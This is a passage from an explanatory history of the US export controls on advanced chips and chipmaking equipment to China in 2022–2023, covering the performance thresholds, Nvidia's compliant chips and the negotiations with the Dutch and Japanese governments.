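In July 2022 Estevez told both houses of Congress that he was reviewing BIS's whole policy towards China, and he later described the October rule as part of that review. He thought the rule might be the most complex BIS had ever issued. The departments and the Office of Management and Budget reviewed it through the process GAO describes, but officials kept the work fairly secret. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that they wanted to hide from China "the magnitude of what [U.S. officials] were doing".

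### Estevez's checklist

In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Estevez said that he and his colleagues always worked through the same questions before a major control:

- What is the control trying to achieve?
- Is it likely to achieve that, "or are we kidding ourselves?"
- Can the government enforce it?
- What will it do to industry?
- Does it need allies?
- How is the adversary likely to retaliate?

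He was speaking more than three years after the event, and a list like this can make a messy process look tidy. His remarks at CNAS in October 2022 show that he was already considering most of the questions then, though some of the answers were uncomfortable.

In 2026, Estevez described the aim as slowing the development of AI for military applications in China. He expected any slowdown to wear off because China would spend heavily to get around the controls. At CNAS, he said officials always assess whether foreign companies will design American parts out of their products. That risk was one reason to want agreements with allied governments, since a company cannot escape a control by dropping its American suppliers if its own government has imposed the same control.

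BIS had one export control officer in Beijing for enforcement. Estevez argued that American intelligence agencies and allied governments supported this officer, and said he could always use more resources.

The question about industry seems at odds with Estevez's claim that BIS did not balance trade against security. He reconciled the two by using a product's availability from other sellers to judge whether a control would work. If an American company could not sell something available everywhere else, he said, the government might feel good about itself but would not have stopped the threat. By that reasoning, the company's loss matters only when it brings no gain in security. A questioner from the Carnegie Endowment raised the possibility that the controls would damage China's civilian economy more than its military. Estevez said that this could be a consideration but that national security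 would trump it.

Allied support was the plan's weakest point. The day before the release, a senior official conceded to reporters, in remarks carried by Prasashan, that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us" and might harm American technological leadership. The administration went ahead knowing that allied support was inadequate and expecting to improve it later. Estevez called acting first a "down payment" that showed allies the United States had "skin in the game".

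### Judging how China might retaliate

Former White House officials told WIRED that they worked intensively on how China might respond. They were sure it would react badly but did not know how. It might punish a famous American company such as Apple or cut off supplies of critical minerals, and they had to consider what Washington could do in return. Estevez said the intelligence agencies gave estimates of what was likely: "No one said, 'they're definitely going to do this.'"

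China's first response was mild. Estevez noted at CNAS that the Communist Party had gone into its congress right after the release, and he declined to predict what would follow. The Wire China wrote in a 2025 history that the controls set off a cycle of retaliation, with China increasingly restricting American access to critical minerals and rare earths. But Estevez told the magazine in 2026 that the rare earth restrictions were a response to tariffs, and that China would have answered the chip controls when they came out if it had wanted to. He accepted that China had learned from watching the United States use chokepoints. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the delay between the chip controls and the rare earth restrictions counts in its favour.

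### Why the rule came out in October

When Estevez was asked at CNAS why the administration had not waited for the Dutch and the Japanese, he said, "The timing just worked out, frankly." He said the rule was complicated, it was ready, and they "decided to execute it". Others remember more pressure than he described.

The timing depended partly on Nvidia's production schedule. In 2022 the company was preparing to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it. They also wanted to act while China still had little ability to make advanced chips. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan were moving slowly, so waiting for a joint announcement could have meant missing both chances.

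In July, SMIC was reported to have cleared a major technical hurdle and produced a chip that rivalled some of the complex chips made in Taiwan. The Times reported an "explosion of dissatisfaction" at the White House and in Congress. SMIC had been on the Entity List since late 2020, but Biden officials believed that industry had weakened the restrictions on it.

On 2 August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In the week after she left, almost 200 Chinese aircraft entered the island's air defence identification zone. More than a dozen Chinese warships sailed in and around the Taiwan Strait, and the Chinese military fired missiles into the sea nearby. A former official told The Wire China that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls and made steps already under way "all the more urgent", but that the controls were not a direct response. An official quoted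 by Chivvis and Hsia said that the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Both officials are anonymous and may be the same person, which weakens the evidence.

The visit may help explain why senior officials stopped hesitating over a rule that BIS had already been working on for months. They had worried that the controls would harm relations with Beijing, but after the visit almost all communication between the two governments ceased, so there was less left to damage. But they did not wait for relations to recover. On 24 September, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed a possible meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping, and the rule came out two weeks later.

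### The August letters

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia in a private letter that it now needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. AMD, its main American rival in AI chips, received a similar letter. The Times reported that letters also barred equipment manufacturers from selling certain products to China.

The letters let BIS restrict particular products at once while it finished a rule that ran to 139 pages. Only some of the rule's measures took effect immediately, contrary to Palmer's account. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the equipment restrictions applied from the day of release, 7 October, the limits on what Americans could do in Chinese factories from 12 October, and the controls on AI chips and supercomputers from 21 October. Without the letters, Chinese buyers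 would have had two weeks' public notice in which to order H100s before the controls began.

### How much of a surprise it was

Harrell told Palmer that officials had learned from Huawei's stockpiling that "you need the element of surprise." The need for surprise was one reason BIS chose an interim final rule. The comment period ran until 12 December, and every part of the rule was in force by then.

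BIS could instead have issued the equipment controls under Section 1758 of the 2018 Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies and would have involved a notice-and-comment period. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau said it declined to use Section 1758 because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

The secrecy was limited because the government also needed to prepare companies and allies. Toolmakers had known since March that restrictions were coming. Estevez said that allied governments were not surprised, that foreign companies with factories in China had talked with BIS beforehand, and that the rule was "not complete shock to industry". The August letters also became a public clue once Nvidia disclosed its own in a filing. Gregory Allen argued in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that an earlier step would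 have made no sense if it were the only one the administration took, and that industry experts had been "waiting for the other shoe to drop".

People had not expected the scale of the rule. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that the United States would not sell AI chips to China at all. Estevez thought the limits on individual Americans had surprised a lot of people. BIS had mostly succeeded in hiding how far the rule would go and exactly when it would arrive, which buyers would have needed to know to stockpile the right things.

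### What the rule did about chips and supercomputers

BIS added two entries to the Commerce Control List, one for chips above certain performance limits and one for computers and components that contain them. Exporters now needed a licence to send either to China. The bureau gave "regional stability" as the reason and said it would replace these unilateral controls if an international export control group adopted its own.

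Two new foreign direct product rules extended these chip controls, and the end-use control on supercomputers in China, to goods made abroad. Estevez explained that a Chinese company that designed an advanced chip could no longer have TSMC make it and send it back. A Chinese company also needed an American licence to export the technology for an advanced chip to any other country, including to a factory that would make the chip, if it had used certain American software to develop that technology. BIS said that chips designed by Chinese organisations had been put to military use before.

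A third change widened an existing version of the rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Four of them had been listed since 2015 because BIS linked them to supercomputers believed to be used in work on nuclear explosives.

### What it did about chip factories

Each entry on the Entity List was tied to a particular name and address, which made it fairly easy to evade, Ivan Kanapathy, a former China director at the NSC, told the Times. The October rule attached the restriction to what a factory produced. Any fab in China fell under it if it made chips at or beyond these thresholds:

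| Type of chip | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, which process data | Non-planar transistors (built upwards from the surface instead of flat) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below |
| DRAM, the working memory of a computer | A half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half the distance between repeated features) |
| NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off | 128 layers or more |

Experts quoted in the Prasashan report said that most of these thresholds were two or three generations behind the best in the world but matched what China could make at the time. Estevez said that China could keep making chips at 28 nanometres and above, "things for washing machines and the like". He admitted that a factory can reach finer dimensions by using an older tool repeatedly, though he did not think it could do so at scale.

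Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories above the thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would decide case by case for factories in China owned by multinational companies. Another provision required licences for items that Chinese companies would use to develop or produce chipmaking equipment. Estevez said its purpose was to stop China from copying the tools it could no longer buy.

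### What it did about US persons

Machines already in China still needed engineers to install, adjust and repair them, and many of those engineers were American. BIS found a legal basis for controlling their work in the 2018 Act, which directs the government to control Americans' activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

Existing controls of this kind generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to such a weapon. An engineer servicing a machine in a commercial Chinese fab would not normally know that. BIS reasoned that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, had made it too difficult to tell where a chip would end up. It therefore required Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production, even when they could not determine what the chips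 were for.

Because the limits applied to people rather than products, they also covered Americans who worked with foreign-made equipment that was otherwise outside American export rules, a useful side effect for Washington. When reporters asked Estevez how many people had already left their jobs or left China as a result, he did not have a number. He said BIS would issue clarifications. He also said he wanted to stop the people who made decisions or worked on the production lines and "was not trying to go after the billing clerk".

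BIS also issued a temporary general licence that let companies continue limited manufacturing in China of products for use elsewhere. Suppliers immediately began halting shipments to China. Within a week, Intel, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix said they had received temporary exemptions.

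## Setting the limits on AI chips in 2022 and resetting them in 2023

Under the October 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a licence if it reached set thresholds for both computing speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon began selling China a chip that computed as fast as the restricted A100 but had a slower interconnect. BIS took a year to stop those sales, and the limits it set in October 2023 still allowed sales of another chip designed for China, the H20.

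### Why the rule needed a number

Exporters have to know whether a product needs a licence before they ship it, and they cannot measure a chip against a phrase like "advanced AI". When asked how BIS had defined AI for the rule, Kendler (2022) answered in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI.

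BIS could also have restricted products by name, as it had in its August letters to Nvidia and AMD, but a letter binds only the company that receives it. Someone who sent a question to Kendler's briefing pointed out that computer manufacturers, who build these chips into larger machines, had not received one. A numerical limit covers every seller and chips not yet designed. Kendler said the limit would apply to foreign-made chips and to Chinese designs that met it.

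The drawback of a published limit is that chip designers know exactly how much performance they have to give up to stay below it. The limit can also cover products that officials never meant to restrict. After the rule came out, one commenter asked about parts for routers and switches that reached the limits. In the preamble to its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not intended to control telecommunications equipment. But it did require a licence for a general-purpose computer containing even one restricted chip, because otherwise a buyer could get the chip by ordering the computer.

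### The 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the first limits in a new entry on the Commerce Control List. A chip came under the entry only if it reached both of them:

- **Computing:** 4,800 or more, calculated as the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation
- **Interconnect:** 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting data that moves in either direction between the chip and other chips, except working memory

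The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a company can quote very different speeds for the same product. Multiplying each speed by its bit length makes the speeds comparable. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip gets different results at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

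Nvidia's specifications for the A100 give 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the speed doubles to 624 trillion operations per second, and the result is the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rule excluded these speeds. NVLink, which connects Nvidia's chips, runs at 600 gigabytes per second on the A100.

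The A100 was therefore 4 percent above the computing limit, and its NVLink speed exactly matched the interconnect limit. BIS probably chose both figures with that chip in mind. The newer H100 was far above both limits. It performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a result of about 15,800, and its NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes per second.

According to Kendler, the separate control on supercomputers in China applied to machines capable of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits (100 quadrillion calculations per second) within a specified physical volume.

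### Why there was an interconnect test

The chips that train a large AI model together have to keep sending each other their results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend more time waiting. A chip in a games console may also do many calculations at once, but it works alone, so it has little need for a fast connection to other chips.

Gregory Allen used this difference to explain the test in his October 2022 analysis for CSIS. He wrote that the White House was trying to restrict only chips designed for data centres and supercomputers, and that China would still be able to buy powerful chips made for individual computers. Allen was interpreting the policy from outside the government, but his reading fits Kendler's statement that BIS had scoped the whole rule narrowly to affect commercial activity as little as possible.

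The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also knew that it might have set the wrong limits, and in the rule it asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for these chips.

### How the A800 and H800 escaped

To make the A800, Nvidia took the A100 and lowered its interconnect bandwidth to 400 gigabytes per second, a figure given in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. It kept the computing power, so the first calculation does not change:

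312 × 16 = 4,992

The A800's processing performance was still above the 4,800 limit, but a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. Its interconnect speed was 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600, so Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese customers without a licence from BIS.

The H800 was the same kind of product, based on the H100. CSIS gives its interconnect bandwidth as 300 gigabytes per second and other accounts give 400, both below the bandwidth limit. For AI work, the H800 computed as fast as the H100, scoring about 15,800, more than three times the computing limit.

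The H800 exposed a larger problem than the A800 did. The 2022 rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, so it put no ceiling on computing power. Nvidia could have made each new generation of chips faster and sold it in China, as long as the interconnect stayed below 600 gigabytes per second. That would have undercut Sullivan's aim of widening the American lead as American chips improved.

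In its criticism of the test, CSIS says BIS underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, an approach that is inefficient but works. It also says manufacturers could easily get around an interconnect limit, either by understating the speed or by selling chips with a "configurable" speed that the buyer could raise later.

The text of the rule supports only part of the second criticism. The entry covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the restricted bandwidth, so a chip that a buyer could legally reset to 600 gigabytes per second needed a licence from the start. There was a more realistic danger that manufacturers would understate a chip's speed, because BIS relied on the highest speed they claimed in a manual or brochure. But Nvidia needed neither method, because the A800's lower speed was real and legal.

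### How many chips China bought

Chinese companies had about a year to buy chips that were almost as good as the restricted ones. They could stockpile "billions of dollars" of them in that time, according to a December 2024 Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes, in a passage that draws on comments by Allen. The article does not give the number of chips or divide the total between the A800 and the H800. Because the two chips differed so much in computing power, the dollar total is a poor measure of how much capacity China gained.

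Commenters asked why the 2022 rule had come with so little notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The gap in the chip limits gave buyers about a year to acquire AI chips.

### The argument over the new limit

Four former officials told The Wire China that officials debated the new performance threshold for months in 2023. One person told the magazine that Commerce, under Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the other three agencies (presumably Defense, Energy and State) and the White House rejected the idea. The same person said Raimondo supported extending the controls to more places and tightening them in other ways.

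Raimondo did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so a single anonymous source is the only evidence for the proposal. The account is plausible because Commerce had also wanted a narrower list than the White House did in 2022. Raimondo doubted how much controls could achieve, and said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

If the account is right, Commerce may still have wanted a tighter rule. The A800 had less than a third of the H800's computing power, so a limit just above the A800 would have ended sales of the H800 and put a ceiling on computing power for the first time. The Wire China does not say whether Commerce wanted that limit or wanted to keep the interconnect test. If it wanted to keep the test, the dispute was about whether to tighten the chip limit at all, rather than how far to tighten it.

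Raimondo's reported support for the other measures is consistent with the proposal. An official could want Nvidia to keep selling China a moderately powerful chip and also want to stop Chinese companies from buying better ones through foreign subsidiaries. The decision on the chip affected how much business an American company would lose, while the measure on subsidiaries was mostly about evasion.

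In public, Raimondo defended the stricter rules. When she announced them on 17 October 2023, she told reporters that the goal was the same as it had always been, according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) likewise presented them as updates to reinforce the existing restrictions. Raimondo may have argued for allowing an A800-class chip a few months earlier, but at the Reagan National Defense Forum that December she warned chip companies against redesigning a chip around a "cut line" so that China could still use it for AI. "I'm going to control it the very next day," she said, in remarks quoted by CSIS.

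### The 2023 formula

BIS had also received complaints that its first calculation was unclear. One commenter pointed out that the rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. For some kinds of circuit, the 2022 text counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit with N inputs updated its output. BIS considered publishing a practical guide but decided instead to rewrite the calculation, with help from a technical advisory committee.

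The new measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security defined it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what the chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The A100 can do 156 trillion of these calculations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. This is the same result as before, because BIS had made the measure clearer without changing its scale.

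More importantly, BIS dropped the interconnect test. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips, which brought both the A800 and H800 under the rule. In the preamble, BIS mistakenly told one commenter that it had retained the interconnect parameter, but the control entry does not include it.

BIS added a second test, performance density, which it said would stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones that together were equally powerful. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, counting only the silicon with non-planar transistors, the kind used in advanced chips.

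Under the density test, BIS would still restrict the A100 if Nvidia divided the design into three equal chips. The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Each smaller chip would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but it would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be about 6.0. If Nvidia divided the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not be restricted, because the density test applied only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips to get the same computing power.

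BIS combined the two measures to create two levels of control. The table shows how they applied to data-centre chips bound for China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS before exporting |
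| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS before exporting |

The 2023 rule kept the limit for computing power alone at 4,800, although CSIS describes the change as a cut in the computing threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. A chip between the two figures came under the rule only if it was also dense enough.

The lower level covered chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large AI systems. A seller had to notify BIS before the first shipment under an order, and BIS and the other departments then had 25 days to decide whether the sale was a security risk. If they did not object, the seller could ship without a licence. Sellers could not use this procedure for military customers.

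The interconnect test had apparently been meant to spare gaming chips, so BIS also needed a new way to do that. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. Sellers of gaming chips above that level had to give the same advance notice. BIS asked for comments on how to define the exemption more precisely.

### More countries and Chinese companies abroad

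The 2022 licence requirement for AI chips applied to shipments to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had since added Macau. Chinese companies could avoid the requirement by buying chips through subsidiaries elsewhere. In the 2023 rule, BIS cited credible public reports that they were doing so, and that they were using and operating data centres outside China that contained restricted chips.

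BIS responded by extending the licence requirement to three existing groups of countries, which it had listed because of national security concerns, missile technology concerns or a US arms embargo. Close partners of the United States in these groups were exempt. CSIS counts 43 additional countries, which BIS chose mainly to keep chips from reaching China through them.

The new requirement let Washington check chip sales to most of these countries without banning them. BIS would presume approval unless the destination was under a US arms embargo, in which case it would presume denial. Data centres in the Gulf and Shanghai both now needed a licence for the most powerful chips, but Washington treated their applications very differently.

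The presumption of approval did not extend to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent company there. BIS required a licence for sales to these companies even in countries where other buyers did not need one. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the rule by ordering chips through a subsidiary in a friendly country.

In 2023, BIS still let Chinese developers rent computing power from foreign companies that owned the chips. It asked cloud computing companies and others to comment on possible further rules, including a requirement to check their customers' identities.

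### Why the H20 stayed legal

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS changed the limits. According to its specifications, the chip performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so it needs no further doubling:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres:

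Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

Because the H20's TPP was below 2,400, the rule would have covered it only if its density had been at least 3.2. Its density was lower, so Nvidia needed neither a licence nor the 25-day notice. The H20's TPP was just over 1 percent below 2,400, and at that level the density limit dropped to 1.6, which the chip would have exceeded.

The density test was meant to catch small chips that were powerful for their size, but the H20 is a large chip with little computing power for its size. Nvidia kept the full area of the H100 and cut its computing power by about 85 percent, which lowered both the TPP and the density. A chip with the H20's TPP would have needed an area of at least 740 square millimetres to stay under the density limit.

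The next table compares the five chips. The figures are rounded, and the last two columns show whether a sale to an ordinary Chinese company needed a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Licence | Licence |
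| H800 | 15,800 | 300 or 400 | 19 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has less than half the computing power of the A800, so it is much weaker for training. But its interconnect is more than twice as fast, because BIS no longer limited interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia lists its memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read from its memory, as 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Neither the 2022 limits nor the 2023 formula covered memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users.

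Biden officials say they would eventually have banned the H20, according to The Wire China. An official in the second Trump administration, which restricted the chip in 2025 and later allowed sales again, told the magazine that the Biden administration had left it uncontrolled.

The Biden officials' claim is impossible to test, and it is convenient for them. They had done the same thing before, when they closed the A800 gap after a year. But they were in office for about 15 months after the 2023 rule came out and issued two more major sets of chip controls, neither of which stopped H20 sales, even though Raimondo had promised to act the very next day. Some officials may have wanted a ban and lost the argument, or they may have thought at first that the H20 was weak enough to sell.

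### Whether officials bungled the limits

Allen is the best-known critic of how the administration set the limits. He told The Washington Post, in the article Stars and Stripes carried, that the 2022 controls made America's intentions "crystal clear" but got the performance specifications wrong. China had every reason to build its own chips and could keep buying good American ones in the meantime. Allen's phrase "bungled implementation" comes from the same article, where he was mainly criticising the December 2024 controls. He thought there was a reasonable case for selling China very little and a "halfway logical" one for selling it everything, but that announcing a cut-off and leaving large gaps in it was the worst choice.

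Kendler gave The Wire China a different explanation. "We did the best we could with the information we had," she said, adding that officials had to keep updating the rules as that information changed. Other former export control officials agreed that the technical parameters are the hardest part of a control to get right. The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise said in 2023 that, after the first rule took effect, it learned from public reporting, comments and the intelligence agencies that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models.

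This explains some of the changes better than others. BIS could not have known exactly how Chinese companies would use their foreign subsidiaries, but officials did not need new information to foresee the A800. The controls covered only chips that met both limits, so a company could escape them by lowering one number, and the A100's NVLink speed was already exactly at the interconnect limit. Officials could not be sure how much a slower interconnect would hurt training. They seem to have expected it to matter more than it did, and they set no separate limit on computing power in case they were wrong.

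The secrecy of the 2022 rule may have made this mistake more likely. Some commenters told BIS to consult industry properly before publishing such complex rules. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees in 2022 but had needed to act fast, and that it later worked with them extensively on the new parameters. If BIS had published a draft, outside engineers could have pointed out the gap within days, but Chinese buyers would also have had time to stockpile chips.

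The H20 is weaker evidence of bungling. Any numerical limit leaves some chip just below it, so a limit should be judged by how useful that chip is. By that standard the 2023 limits were much better than those of 2022, since the TPP of the best data-centre chip Nvidia offered China without a licence fell from about 15,800 to 2,368. The H20's main strength was its memory, which BIS had not tried to limit in either rule. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but the H20 remained on sale.

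## Bargaining with the Netherlands, Japan and other allies

BIS could limit China's access to AI chips largely without help from other governments. The leading chips came from two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, and the FDPR covered the factories in Taiwan that made them. Taiwan had also announced that it would support enforcement of the rule, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 CSIS paper by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson. BIS needed more help to limit access to chipmaking equipment, because China could buy much of it from Dutch and Japanese companies.

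### What each country's toolmakers supply

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, its machines deposit a thin film on a silicon wafer, print a pattern on the film with light, etch away the unwanted material and inspect the result. No single country makes all the best machines for these steps.

| Country | Main companies | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Deposition, etching and process control (measurement and inspection) |
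| Netherlands | ASML | Lithography, including every extreme ultraviolet machine |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon | Deposition and etching, machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and some lithography |

Nearly every Chinese fab depended on American machines. But in 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 percent of the world market for the lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. CSIS judged that the Netherlands and Japan held an even stronger chokepoint than the United States.

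If only the United States stopped selling chipmaking equipment, China would still have access to lithography machines and could look for replacements for the American machines. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly avoided the fields that American companies dominated, because developing a rival machine could cost billions of dollars and win few customers. A large Chinese market without American competitors might justify that expense. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The Dutch and Japanese companies could then use their new machines to win customers from American companies in other countries.

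A Dutch halt without a Japanese one would have had a similar weakness, because Japanese companies also made immersion lithography machines, the most advanced kind after extreme ultraviolet, and could have tried to take ASML's place. East Asia Forum suggested that Canon and Nikon might use the export curbs to revive their lithography businesses, depending on how Japan applied its own rules.

Washington therefore wanted both governments to stop their companies from selling China advanced lithography machines or substitutes for the American tools it could no longer buy.

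### The talks of 2022

The Dutch government had already accepted part of the American argument. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly used classified intelligence to persuade the Dutch to block exports of extreme ultraviolet machines (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). An internal Dutch defence ministry memo of October 2020 concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to face advanced weapons one day. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, which it called the Netherlands' most important security partner.

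Biden's officials wanted the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of older machines too, and to risk Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned publicly that going along with the Americans would not be "without consequences". Months of talks in 2022 had produced no agreement when BIS released its October rule.

With its "down payment", Washington showed its allies that it would also bear the cost of controls. Speed also mattered, because Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could.

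Acting first also created a risk for the negotiations. Once American companies had left part of the Chinese market, Dutch and Japanese companies stood to gain from every month their governments delayed. Washington could offer to relax its rule if the talks failed, but that would have meant abandoning the policy.

Estevez told WIRED that the pitch to both governments was "Artificial intelligence is the future", and that "they bought that". His military argument for the controls also seemed to influence them.

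In December 2022 the Commerce Department added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, to the Entity List. The company's machines were more than 15 years behind the Dutch and Japanese ones. CSIS thought the listing probably helped the talks, because it made it harder for the company to get foreign parts and expertise, and so less likely that a Chinese competitor would take the sales ASML gave up.

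### The agreement of January 2023

Biden met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 13 January 2023 and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, four days later. That month Sullivan also hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts, separately, at Blair House, the government's guest house. The Wire China reported that he gave them three arrows stitched together on white fabric, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of January both countries had agreed to follow the American lead.

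It is unclear how formal the agreement was. WIRED wrote that the officials came to Blair House to sign an agreement on parallel controls. Some officials told CSIS at the time that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since they still had details to settle. Both could be accurate if the officials signed a short text and left the details for later. The governments published nothing, probably hoping to make China less likely to retaliate.

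People with knowledge of the agreement confirmed to CSIS that it covered both American requests, but did not say which lithography machines counted as advanced. CSIS inferred that immersion machines did, because the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended restricting both immersion and extreme ultraviolet machines to hold China back from making chips at 16 nanometres and below. The Dutch announcement in March largely confirmed this, though the first Dutch rule covered only the most advanced immersion models.

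### The Dutch and Japanese rules

The Dutch and Japanese governments could not rely on the existing international list of dual-use goods, which is maintained by the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, which include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, agree to license exports of the listed goods. Every member must consent to changes to the list, and Russia had made clear that it would block them.

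The Wassenaar list covered a lithography machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or if it could print features of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the first test did not apply. For the second, the list used a formula that multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides it by the numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles at which the lens can focus light. The best immersion machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35:

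193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres

They therefore fell outside the list. A fab can use them to print much finer features by exposing the same layer several times, but the formula doesn't account for repeated exposures.

Both governments turned to national powers instead. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which lets the government require licences for exports that could obstruct international peace and security. The Dutch government used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows a member state to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Ministers could do this by order, although ASML had expected that parliament would need to pass new laws. CSIS had expected the government to use a different EU provision, on weapons of mass destruction.

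This table gives the main rules on chipmaking equipment, drawn mostly from Allen and Goldston.

| Date | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The most advanced immersion lithography and deposition tools; announced in March, in force from 1 September | 23 types of equipment; announced in March, in force from July |
| September 2024 | More types of deep ultraviolet lithography machine | Certain electron microscopes, and technology for a newer transistor design |
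| January 2025 | Measuring and testing equipment and related software, from 1 April | A plan to add 21 items, including more advanced equipment |

The first Dutch rule was narrow. It defined the tools by the technology they used or by a performance threshold, according to CSIS's translation of the regulation, *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*. It required a licence only for exports outside the EU, as Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* explained. The ministry expected only 24 one-off applications and 20 more each year, according to Hogan Lovells' *New Dutch export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it did not expect a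 material effect on its business.

The months between announcement and enforcement gave Chinese companies time to buy equipment. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Allen and Goldston, who cite these figures from a Financial Times analysis of customs data, call the buying a "massive stockpiling effort". BIS had avoided such a delay with its own equipment restrictions.

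### How the two governments explained themselves

Dutch ministers presented the controls as their own security policy. Their March 2023 letter to parliament, quoted in WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023), set out three goals:

- to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
- to prevent undesirable long-term strategic dependence
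- to maintain Dutch technological leadership

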